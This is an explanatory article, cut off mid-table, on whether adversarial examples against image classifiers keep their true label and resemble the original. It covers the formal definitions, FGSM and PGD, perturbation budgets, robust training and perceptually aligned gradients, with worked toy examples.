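# Feasibility of adversarial examples: do attacked images still look like the original and keep its label?

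## What is a feasible adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a neural network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. The problem persists in recent systems. In a test from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 compared an AI-generated picture of a woman with an altered copy and described two people of different genders.

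The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attack adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classification changes to "gibbon". The classifier is GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The new classification is a mistake only if the altered picture still shows a panda. Anybody who looks at the picture can confirm that it does, but the attack includes no such check.

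An attack changes the image to raise the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from a given label. The network's weights, which training adjusted to lower the loss, stay fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The attacker keeps the size of the total change, measured with an ℓp norm, within a limit called the perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.

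The one-step attack behind the panda picture, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, L the loss and y the label of the original. Each pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Small-step attacks repeat the move with a smaller step and bring the image back within the budget whenever it goes over. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes the best known of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), as a multi-step variant of FGSM. The same attacks are used for defence in adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out.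 The network trains on attacked images instead of clean ones, which produces a robust model, one that tends to keep its answer under changes within the budget.

The label y stays fixed at every step, and no term in the formula depends on what the altered image shows.

### Label kept, visually close, imperceptible

A change is label-preserving if the reference labeller gives the altered image the same label as the original. The reference labeller is whoever decides which label is correct, usually a group of people. It is also called the "oracle", "base classifier" or "ground truth" in papers. An altered image is visually close if people judge it similar to the original, even if they can see a difference. A change is imperceptible if people cannot detect it.

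Definitions in the literature tend not to separate these requirements. For instance, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small change to a real one, and adds that the two can look identical to the human eye. This is not a problem for the panda. If people cannot detect a change, they have no reason to alter their label and no difference to judge, so an imperceptible change also meets the other two requirements. However, a change can meet those two requirements and still be perceptible.

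Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, took a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of digits, and shifted the grey levels of the digit and the background. The change is easy to see and the digit is still a 7, but three networks classified it as 8, 8 and 2. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arbitrarily changed the backgrounds of MNIST digits, leaving only the pen strokes and the pixels next to them intact. The digit stays legible, so its label is still correct, although the image as a whole looks quite different. A classifier that nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget had no resistance to this attack.

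An image can also lose its original label while most of the picture stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels.

An adversarial example is feasible when it keeps the original image's label and looks similar to it. The 7 with new grey levels may be feasible, depending on how strictly people judge similarity, but the cluttered digits and the 3 that became a 5 are not.

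The word "feasible" has no settled meaning. Many papers use "valid" instead, and often mean only that the image keeps its label. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) accepts any transformation that preserves the meaning of the image, and counts an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong as an adversarial example with zero perturbation. In work on tabular data, the rows and columns of databases, feasibility concerns whether the entries are plausible. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) gives an age of 200 years as an example of an implausible entry. For the attack *CaFA* (2025), a feasible success is an altered record that complies with the database's constraints and that the classifier gets wrong, but the alteration may also have changed the record's correct label. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*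 (2025) found that tabular papers also differ from one another, with approaches ranging from simplistic assumptions to detailed models of real-world constraints. In optimisation, a feasible point is any point that satisfies the constraints. In that sense every image inside the budget is feasible, including the 5, which lies within an ℓ0 budget that papers on robustness typically report.

### Four definitions and one altered digit

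The 3 that became a 5 is a useful example because its correct label changes, so the formal definitions of an adversarial example give different results for it. Let h be the classifier and c the reference labeller, so that c(x) = 3 and c(x′) = 5, and suppose the classifier labels the original correctly, h(x) = 3.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions by what the classifier's answer on the altered image, h(x′), must differ from. It must differ from the classifier's answer on the original image under "prediction change", from the correct label of the original under "corrupted instance", and from the correct label of the altered image under "error region". *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) proposes a stricter definition, in which the reference labeller must give both images the same label and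 the classifier must have been right about the original. All four definitions require x′ to be close to x under a chosen distance. The table shows whether the altered digit counts as an adversarial example under each definition, for three possible classifier answers.

| Definition | Condition | Answer "3" | Answer "5" | Answer "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | no | yes | yes |
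| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | no | yes | yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | yes | no | yes |
| Suggala and colleagues | h(x) = c(x) = c(x′) and h(x′) ≠ c(x) | no | no | no |

Prediction change and corrupted instance agree throughout the table because the classifier was right about the original. If it had been wrong, they could have differed.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to make classifiers wrongly keep the answer "3" after an image of a 3 had been changed to show a 5, and some robust models do. Only the error-region definition counts this as a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance adversarial example if its correct label has changed to another meaningful label but the classifier's answer has not. They call the usual kind, in which the answer changes, a sensitivity adversarial example.

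Two of the definitions count the attack as successful even though a classifier that answers "5" has read the new digit correctly. Suggala and colleagues object to this. The usual objective holds the label y fixed in the whole neighbourhood of x and penalises a classifier for any other answer there, even at points where the correct label is different. They reproduce images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, to show that a change to 4.5% of the pixels, or one within an ℓ2 budget of 6, can alter the true label. Their definition excludes such cases. It also excludes images that the classifier misread before the attack, which they treat as ordinary classification errors.

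The answer "8" is wrong for both the old image and the new one, but it fails the test of Suggala and colleagues because the correct label changed. Diochnos and colleagues, citing a 2018 version of that work, paraphrase the test as a requirement that h(x′) differ from both c(x) and c(x′), which the 8 would pass. Suggala and colleagues work with only two classes, where an answer can differ from both correct labels only if those labels are the same, so this part of the test gives the same result in either wording. With ten digits, an answer can differ from both labels even when the labels differ from each other, so the two wordings can give different results.

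All four definitions coincide if the classifier is right about every original and no change inside the budget alters the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues call the condition on the labels "truth proximity". When that condition fails, a definition can overstate or understate a classifier's fragility. A perfect classifier, with h equal to c everywhere, is never wrong, but it may count as fragile under prediction change and corrupted instance because it switches its answer from 3 to 5 when the correct label does.

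Diochnos and colleagues illustrate the opposite mistake with a toy problem. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct answer is yes when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and a learning algorithm has produced a list of 100 that includes them. By the formula for prediction change, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, so the rule looks very robust. Under the error-region definition, the average is at most 6, because the attacker only has to set the 5 bits on the true list to 1. The correct answer is then yes, but the learned rule almost always still outputs no. This is the same failure as with the 3 and the 5, since the correct answer changes and the prediction does not.

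The corrupted-instance definition, which judges answers against c(x), is still appropriate when x′ is a damaged copy of x, such as a bad scan, and the task is to recover what the original showed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adopts this definition for another reason. The experimenters wanted to fool people as well as networks, and humans could have no adversarial examples if the term meant inputs on which the answer departs from human judgement. So they compared each answer with the label that people had given to the clean image.

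### Images without a correct label

A classifier assigns one of its labels to any array of pixels, even pure noise. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes earlier work in which an evolutionary search produced images that people could not recognise but a network classified with high confidence. It is unclear what c(x′) should be for such an image, so Tramèr and colleagues give the reference labeller an extra output, ⊥, for a "garbage class" of inputs that no one can label.

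Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, also use the label 0 for images that belong to no class. Their example has two classes, panda (1) and wombat (−1), and a reference labeller g. A photograph of a panda gets the label 1, and a picture of noise gets 0. The photograph with a little of the noise added still gets 1, because a person would still call it a panda. They define an adversarial example as an image x′ that lies within a distance δ of x, satisfies g(x) · g(x′) > 0, and is misclassified by a classifier that labels x correctly. The product is positive only if both labels are 1 or both are −1, so the inequality excludes images that have changed class or become noise.

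Inputs that the labeller marks ⊥ need to be excluded explicitly. A classifier can never output ⊥, so if we only compared h(x′) with c(x′), every unrecognisable image would count as an error, and an attacker could succeed by adding enough noise to hide the picture. Tramèr and colleagues therefore state the goal of robust classification as agreeing with the labeller on inputs to which the labeller assigns a class.

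### Why a budget stands in for the label

Three of the four definitions mention a correct label, and two of those require the correct label of the attacked image. That label cannot come from the training data, so a person has to look at the attacked image to label it. As Petersen and Zech note, an attacked photograph is not a regular photograph, so it falls outside the distribution the labelled images came from, even though people can easily label it.

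Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker must know an image's right label to know that the classifier is wrong, but the right label of a new image is unknown until people have labelled it. A gradient-based attack that checked the label would have to ask a person after every step. An attacker can avoid this by starting with an image whose label is known and keeping the change so small that the label probably carries over. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly justifies its ℓ∞ budget by noting that visual indistinguishability, the property that matters, depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously. Tramèr and colleagues likewise report that the broadest definition, any input built so that the classifier disagrees with the labeller, has proven difficult to work with because it relies on the labeller. They prefer to call the budgeted version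 a relaxation of this definition.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the budget as a mechanism for "label propagation". Every image within ε of a labelled image is assumed to have the same label, so a computer can score a classifier on new images without further human labelling. They grant that people cannot tell an image from the original if the ℓp change is sufficiently small. But the test covers only a small part of the space of possible images, and the assumption can fail as ε grows. Because ℓp norms track human vision only loosely, the ε at which it fails differs between images and norms and has to be determined empirically.

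### Do attackers need a close image?

The same paper by Gilmer and colleagues questions the usual set-up from a computer security perspective. They sort attackers by what each attacker may submit. Some must start from a given image and change it in a way nobody can detect. Others may change the image as much as they like if they preserve its content. A third group may submit any input that arouses no suspicion, and a fourth may submit any input that carries a payload, such as an advertisement. The last group may submit anything.

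One search for a real product, service or system where an attacker's changes must be undetectable found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to preserve. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A less visible change would often help the attacker by offering deniability or delaying detection, but a cruder change may still succeed. According to the forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, small changes are popular among researchers simply because one short equation defines them.

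This is a good objection to requiring that attacks be imperceptible, and it also weakens the case for requiring visual closeness. But a reference label is still needed. Gilmer and colleagues themselves adopt the definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed "to cause the model to make a mistake", and they equate the attacker's success with a labelling error. Calling an output a mistake requires some view of what the right output was. For example, if the pirate's stream no longer shows the boxing match, the filter makes no mistake by letting it through.

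The reply leaves open which label is relevant. For the boxing match, it is the original's label, which the changed image must keep. A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no original, so there is no original label to preserve and nothing for the image to stay close to. Of the four conditions in the table, only the error-region one, h(x′) ≠ c(x′), can be applied to that image, because the other three refer to x.

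## Why can a gradient-based attack change the reference label?

A gradient-based attack, unlike the spammer's picture, starts from an existing image with a known label. The standard small-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats an update that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives in essentially this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the original image's label and α is the step size. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new image. After each step, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest image inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, if a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to a distance of ε. The one-step attack FGSM is the same update with a single step of size ε, so it stays inside the budget without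 projection.

The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the label y. Raising the loss therefore lowers p_y, whatever label people would now give to xᵗ. If the attack gradually turns a picture of a frog into a picture of a deer, y is still "frog", and a lower probability for "frog" still counts as a better attack.

Only the projection limits where the attack can go, so the budget alone has to keep the reference label from changing. The usual test of success doesn't check the attacked image's reference label either. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the model's prediction on the attacked image with the original image's label.

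### How far can small steps go?

Step size, number of steps and total budget are separate settings. Ten steps of 2/255 could change a pixel value by 20/255 if the slope kept the same sign throughout, but with a budget of 8/255, the projection holds the change at 8/255 from the fourth step onwards. Attackers usually allow more steps than they need to reach the limit. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used 7 steps of size 2 for training and 20 for its hardest test. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which introduced an earlier small-step version of FGSM, changed each value by 1 per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which for ε = 8 is ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

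Without the projection, small steps do not bound the total change. For example, an attack can turn a black pixel white in 255 steps of 1/255. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attackers also clip each value to the range that an image file can hold, such as 0 to 255. This limit excludes no possible picture. Athalye and colleagues use unlimited distortion to check whether an attack works. With no limit, the attack should defeat any classifier every time, and if it does not, the attacker needs a better attack. Such a success does not show that the classifier made a mistake, because the attacker was free to replace the frog with a deer.

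A budget can also be too large to ensure that the label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* criticises an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. The projection would leave the grey image unchanged, although nobody could tell from it what the original showed.

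The sign function makes the total change larger than ε suggests. To a first approximation, a change δ raises the loss by the sum of δᵢ times the loss's slope at pixel value i. If no value may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. A pixel value with almost no influence on the classifier then moves as far as the most influential one. With d pixel values, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, provided that no slope is exactly zero and no value hits the end of its range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a step of 8/255 has a length of about 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a step of 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, even though each value moves only half as far.

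These small contributions also add up in the classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calculates the effect for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the output changes by εmn. For example, with n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output changes by nearly 1.

People may see little in the same pattern. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ budget. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The added pattern is not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s, and people can easily read digits with changes of this size. With 784 pixels, such a change has an ℓ2 length of 7. In the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the twenty-pixel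 change that turned a 3 into a 5 has a length of at most √20, about 4.5, since no pixel can change by more than 1. Only the shorter change altered the label, so the direction of a change matters as well as its length.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x1 and x2. The reference labeller assigns "plus" if x1 is positive and "minus" if x1 is negative, regardless of x2. The classifier computes the score 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 and predicts "plus" if the score is positive and "minus" if it is negative. It therefore gives x2 more weight than x1, even though x2 has no effect on the reference label. For the image (1, −0.125), the reference label is "plus" because x1 is positive, and the classifier also predicts "plus" because the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

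To raise the loss for "plus", the attacker must lower the score. The gradient of the score is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so moving a distance t directly against it leads to the point (1 − 0.6t, −0.125 − 0.8t). The score there is 0.5 − t, so the classifier switches to "minus" once t exceeds 0.5. The labeller switches once t exceeds about 1.67, where 1 − 0.6t falls below zero. The table uses the standard loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−score)).

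| Distance t | Altered image | Score | Classifier | Labeller | Loss for "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.125) | 0.5 | plus | plus | 0.47 |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.925) | −0.5 | minus | plus | 0.97 |
| 2 | (−0.2, −1.725) | −1.5 | minus | minus | 1.70 |

Each image in this example is just two numbers, with no appearance to compare, so an altered image is feasible if it keeps its label. The attack at t = 1 is feasible, but the attack at t = 2 changes the label, which makes the classifier's new answer correct. The loss is higher at t = 2 than at t = 1, so an attacker with a budget of 2 who maximises the loss passes through the feasible range and ends up outside it. Smaller steps make no difference, because the gradient of a linear classifier points the same way everywhere and twenty steps of 0.1 end at the same place as one step of 2. Stopping as soon as the classifier errs, just past t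 = 0.5, would keep the label in this case.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers both numbers by ε. The classifier's label changes when ε reaches about 0.36, and the labeller's changes when ε reaches 1. The limits are different, but a large enough ε still changes the reference label.

Petersen and Zech prove a version of this for any number of dimensions. Let m_h be the distance from the image to the classifier's boundary, where its answer changes, and m_c the distance to the labeller's boundary. Let φ be the angle between the two sets of weights. Rearranged, the condition in their proof is that a step of length t against the gradient fools the classifier and keeps the label if

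m_h < t < m_c / |cos φ|

In the example, m_h is 0.5, m_c is 1 and cos φ is 0.6, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.67. If the classifier relies on features unrelated to the labeller's, φ is close to 90° and the upper limit is very large. As the classifier's weights turn towards the labeller's, the two limits get closer. The next table shows this for the same image.

| Classifier's weights | Classifier switches at | Labeller switches at | Width of feasible range |
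|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.500 | 1.667 | 1.167 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.725 | 1.250 | 0.525 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.925 | 1.042 | 0.117 |
| (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

In the last row, the classifier uses the same rule as the labeller, so it is never wrong. An attacker can still change its answer by moving the input further than 1, and this counts as a success under the usual test. But the label changes at the same point, so there is no feasible range and stopping early no longer helps.

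The classifier in the third row still makes mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Lowering x2 alone never changes the reference label, and lowering it by about 3.3 fools this classifier. The gradient points mostly along x1 instead, because it follows the shortest path across the classifier's boundary.

We cannot tell from a classifier's high accuracy which row it belongs in. If every real image had x2 = 0, the classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8) would label all of them correctly, since 0.6·x1 always has the same sign as x1. Its gradient would still point mainly along x2. Petersen and Zech construct a similar example where the data lie on a line, and a classifier that labels every point on the line correctly has adversarial examples just off it.

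Many neural networks are linear in patches because they consist of ReLUs, units that output either zero or their input. For these networks, Petersen and Zech show that one gradient step gives a label-preserving adversarial example if the step is smaller than both the distance to the edge of the current patch and the distance to the nearest point that the labeller would label differently. An attacker can compute the step from the network alone, but the distance to a differently labelled point depends on how people label images.

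Longer attacks cross many patches, and the gradient changes along the way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attacked images had very similar losses, although they were about as far apart as random points in the budget. As the budget grew, the total change also became less related to the gradient at the original image. An attacker can therefore choose from many different images with nearly the same loss, but cannot tell from the loss which of them keep their label.

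### Strong and weak features

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, extend the argument to many features with a toy model of data from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xᵢ ~ N(αy, 1) for i = 2, …, d + 1

The first feature, x₁, is strong. With p = 0.9, it matches the label nine times out of ten. Each of the other features is weak. It is normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted only slightly, by α, towards the label. Addepalli and colleagues assume that the reference labeller uses x₁ and ignores the others, which they call spurious.

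An ordinary classifier can predict y accurately from the weak features alone by averaging them and giving x₁ a weight of zero. Averaging cancels much of the noise, leaving a mean of αy and a variance of 1/d. The sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time if α exceeds 3/√d, which is about 0.054 for 3,072 weak features. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, so it can find this classifier, which beats the 90% accuracy available from x₁.

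An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2α can move each weak feature by 2α against the label, which changes its mean to −αy and drops the classifier's accuracy below 1%. Each weak feature moves by only about 0.11, roughly a tenth of its standard deviation. The strong feature does not change, because it has zero weight and so zero gradient. This is an example of Addepalli and colleagues' first observation, that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit spurious features and so do not change the labeller's answer.

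The robust model is a classifier that answers with the sign of x₁. It is only 90% accurate, but changing the weak features doesn't affect it. Since x₁ is the only feature with a gradient, a gradient-based attack can only change x₁. The paper's second observation is that attacks on a robust model use features strongly correlated with the label, so they produce images that change the labeller's answer.

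A theorem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* shows why a robust classifier would need the strong feature. If a classifier's accuracy on clean data is at least 1 − γ, its accuracy under an attack with budget 2α is at most γ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 9% accurate under attack. At 90% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 90%, and the classifier based on x₁ reaches this limit.

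The second observation needs qualification, because the toy model's attack on the robust classifier moves the input towards a different label but not far enough to change it. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.11 takes it from 1 to 0.89. Neither the classifier nor a labeller who reads the feature's sign would give a new answer. A budget above 1 would change both answers, as in the last row of the table above.

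The model also has no labeller who looks at the altered example. Its "oracle" label is y, which is set before the features and stays the same however the attacker changes them. We can add a labeller who reads x₁, but this labeller would be wrong about y 10% of the time and do worse than the ordinary classifier. For photographs, people's answers usually define the correct label, so people cannot be wrong about it in the same way. The model also assumes that people ignore the weak features, which needs evidence for images, and nothing in it corresponds to visual closeness.

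Most real networks probably fall between the two extremes. If a network gives the strong feature even a small weight, a sign step moves that feature by ε, the same amount as every weak one. The label stays the same if the strong feature starts far enough from zero, as x₁ does when it starts at a distance of 1 and moves by 0.11. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that in images this distance depends largely on contrast. They compared examples from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The high-contrast images kept their labels at large budgets, while the low-contrast ones lost them at smaller budgets. They judged only a selection of images by eye, but the result fits the geometry, because the same ε covers more of the distance to another label when the original features are faint.

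### Gradients that look meaningful to people

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) call a classifier's gradients "perceptually aligned" if changing an image to raise the probability of a class adds features that people associate with that class. To test for this, they run a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, with a large budget and inspect the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, these images contained features of the target class when the attacked network was robust, but not when it was an ordinary network.

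*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* had already reported this difference. With large perturbation budgets, people could often mistake the adversarial examples of robust models for real members of the wrong class. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* shows the same difference for a network trained on ImageNet. Images attacked against the ordinary version look like noisy copies of the originals, while those attacked against the robust versions show salient features of the class the classifier wrongly chose.

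The cross-entropy loss helps to explain why these features appear even when the attacker has not chosen a target. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and pᵢ the resulting probability, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises the score of class i fastest relative to the original class. The most probable wrong classes contribute most. If the most probable wrong class for a picture of a frog is "deer", the attack mainly raises the "deer" score relative to the "frog" score. The picture gains deer features and loses frog features if these scores depend on the features that people use, but if they depend on patterns that people ignore, it gains those patterns instead.

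Addepalli and colleagues show a frog from CIFAR-10 that partly resembles a deer after an attack with a budget of 16/255. They regard changes of 8/255 on this dataset as imperceptible and find that changes of 32/255 often alter the label. Between these budgets, some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly modified. For SVHN, they treat changes as imperceptible only up to 4/255, because many of its images have low contrast. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also shows pictures made with budgets much larger than the one used in training. This evidence is good for showing the direction in which attacks on robust models change images, but weaker for showing how often an attack within a standard budget changes the reference label, because measuring that requires human judges and more than a few chosen pictures.

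The Square attack uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that work. Addepalli and colleagues report, again from their own inspection, that its images keep their labels even when the target is a robust network, and they attribute this to the missing gradient. Random changes probably seldom produce an image that looks like a deer.

Ganz and colleagues cite earlier work that also found aligned gradients in models made robust by means other than adversarial training. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. With a suitable training loss, the gradient of such a network points towards the nearest real example of another class. An attacker who followed this gradient would be taking the most direct route to a change of label.

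Ganz and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether aligned gradients make a network more robust. They trained networks on clean images only, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded gradients pointing in a meaningful direction. Some of these directions were crude, such as from the current image towards the average image of another class. Others came from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The resulting networks had aligned gradients and were substantially more robust than ordinary ones. Adding the term to two existing methods of adversarial training raised robustness by up to 2.24% and 5.25%. So we should expect attacks on more robust networks to make more use of features that people recognise.

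However, the relation does not hold at every level of robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with the score of the data distribution, which is the direction that most quickly makes an image more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust models lost both accuracy and alignment. A proposed explanation is that aligned gradients come from robustness to changes that lead away from realistic images. A model can be too robust if it also stops responding to changes that matter for the label.

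*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) alters images to show a person what would have to be different for a classifier to give another answer. It relies on adversarially trained networks because their gradients follow perceptually meaningful directions. The method aims for a visible change of class, which would count as a failure in an adversarial attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that use a network to reconstruct what its training images looked like. The gradients of more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure. This comparison is visual, and the gradients had been rescaled, so their sizes cannot be compared between networks.

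*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a reason not to equate robust models with the last row of the table. It examines a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class, and compares the main directions in which this set varies with those of natural images. The agreement was no better than chance for ordinary models and only slightly better than chance for the most robust ones. This suggests that even the most robust models are still far from the labeller's rule, so attacks on them can produce real mistakes as well as changes of label. The pictures of frogs and deer are consistent with this result, because a gradient is one direction at one image and can look meaningful even if the classifier assigns a great many unrecognisable inputs elsewhere to the same class.

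## Do images that are close in pixel values look alike?

A small-step attack can return any image inside its perturbation budget, and the budget can contain more than faint variations of the original. For example, a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, each from 0 to 1. Noise that moves every value up or down by 12.5/255, about 0.049, has an ℓ2 norm of 0.049 × √150,528, or about 19. It looks like a fine grain over the whole picture. Changing only a patch of 22 × 22 pixels, by moving each of its 1,452 values by 0.5, gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 × √1,452, which is also about 19. The patch covers about 1% of the picture, which is enough to replace a small object.

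Tramèr and colleagues made pairs like this from ImageNet photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple (an ℓ2 change of 19) and a hermit crab with a strawberry (a change of 22). When they instead added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to each original, the pictures still showed a goldfinch and a hermit crab. The same problem should arise in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

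Other norms rank the noise and the patch differently.

| Norm | Noise on every value | Altered patch |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 150,528 | 1,452 |
| ℓ2 | 19 | 19 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.049 | 0.5 |

The noise is the larger change under ℓ0 but the smaller under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm ranks the two changes more sensibly here, but it has the same weakness with other images. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack with an ℓ∞ size of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ size does not have this effect.

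### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues define what it would take for a distance to agree with the reference labeller. Let c be the labeller and x any image with a label. The distance is aligned with the labeller if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever c(x₁) = c(x) and c(x₂) ≠ c(x)

A distance that breaks this rule even once is misaligned. The rule is very demanding because it requires every picture of a goldfinch, in any pose and against any background, to be closer to x than any picture of something else. The ℓ2 norm fails if the noise on the goldfinch photograph is slightly stronger, because the noisy goldfinch is then further from the original than the pineapple.

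Suppose the pineapple picture is at a distance of 19 from the original photograph and the noisy goldfinch is at 20. Any budget that includes the noisy goldfinch then also includes the pineapple picture. With a budget of 21, a classifier that never changes its answer within the budget will label the pineapple picture a goldfinch. A budget of 18 excludes both pictures, so a classifier that never changes its answer within that budget may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch, whose correct label has not changed. Choosing a separate budget for each photograph would not help, because both pictures are altered copies of the same one.

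Lemma 4 of the same paper states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the labeller. The proof shows how to turn either one into the other.

Suppose we have an aligned distance. We pick one labelled example of each class, so ten images for CIFAR-10. To classify a new image, we measure its distance to each of the ten and return the label of the nearest. If the new image shows a frog, the example frog is by definition closer than the other nine examples, so the answer is correct. The same reasoning holds for every class. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 otherwise.

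The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but a distance that misjudges images far from the original can still be reliable very close to it, which is all a small budget requires. Alignment also concerns only labels. The distance built from the perfect classifier puts any two frogs at distance 0, however different they look, so it would be useless for judging whether an altered image looks like the original.

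### Changing a digit within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to study how often a change within the budget can produce an image with a different label. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had trained networks to resist large changes.

Their program starts with a test image, such as an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for one that nearly overlaps it. It can rotate a training image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it or resize it to improve the match. For the ℓ0 edits, the program groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies over only some of them. A generative model trained to produce digits scores how plausible each result is. For the ℓ∞ edits, the program moves every pixel of the original towards the other digit by at most ε. The search does not involve the classifier under test. One of the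 researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. They were reliable judges of unmodified digits, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100 images and by more than 90% on each of the other two.

| Edit | Size of change | Edits that changed the label |
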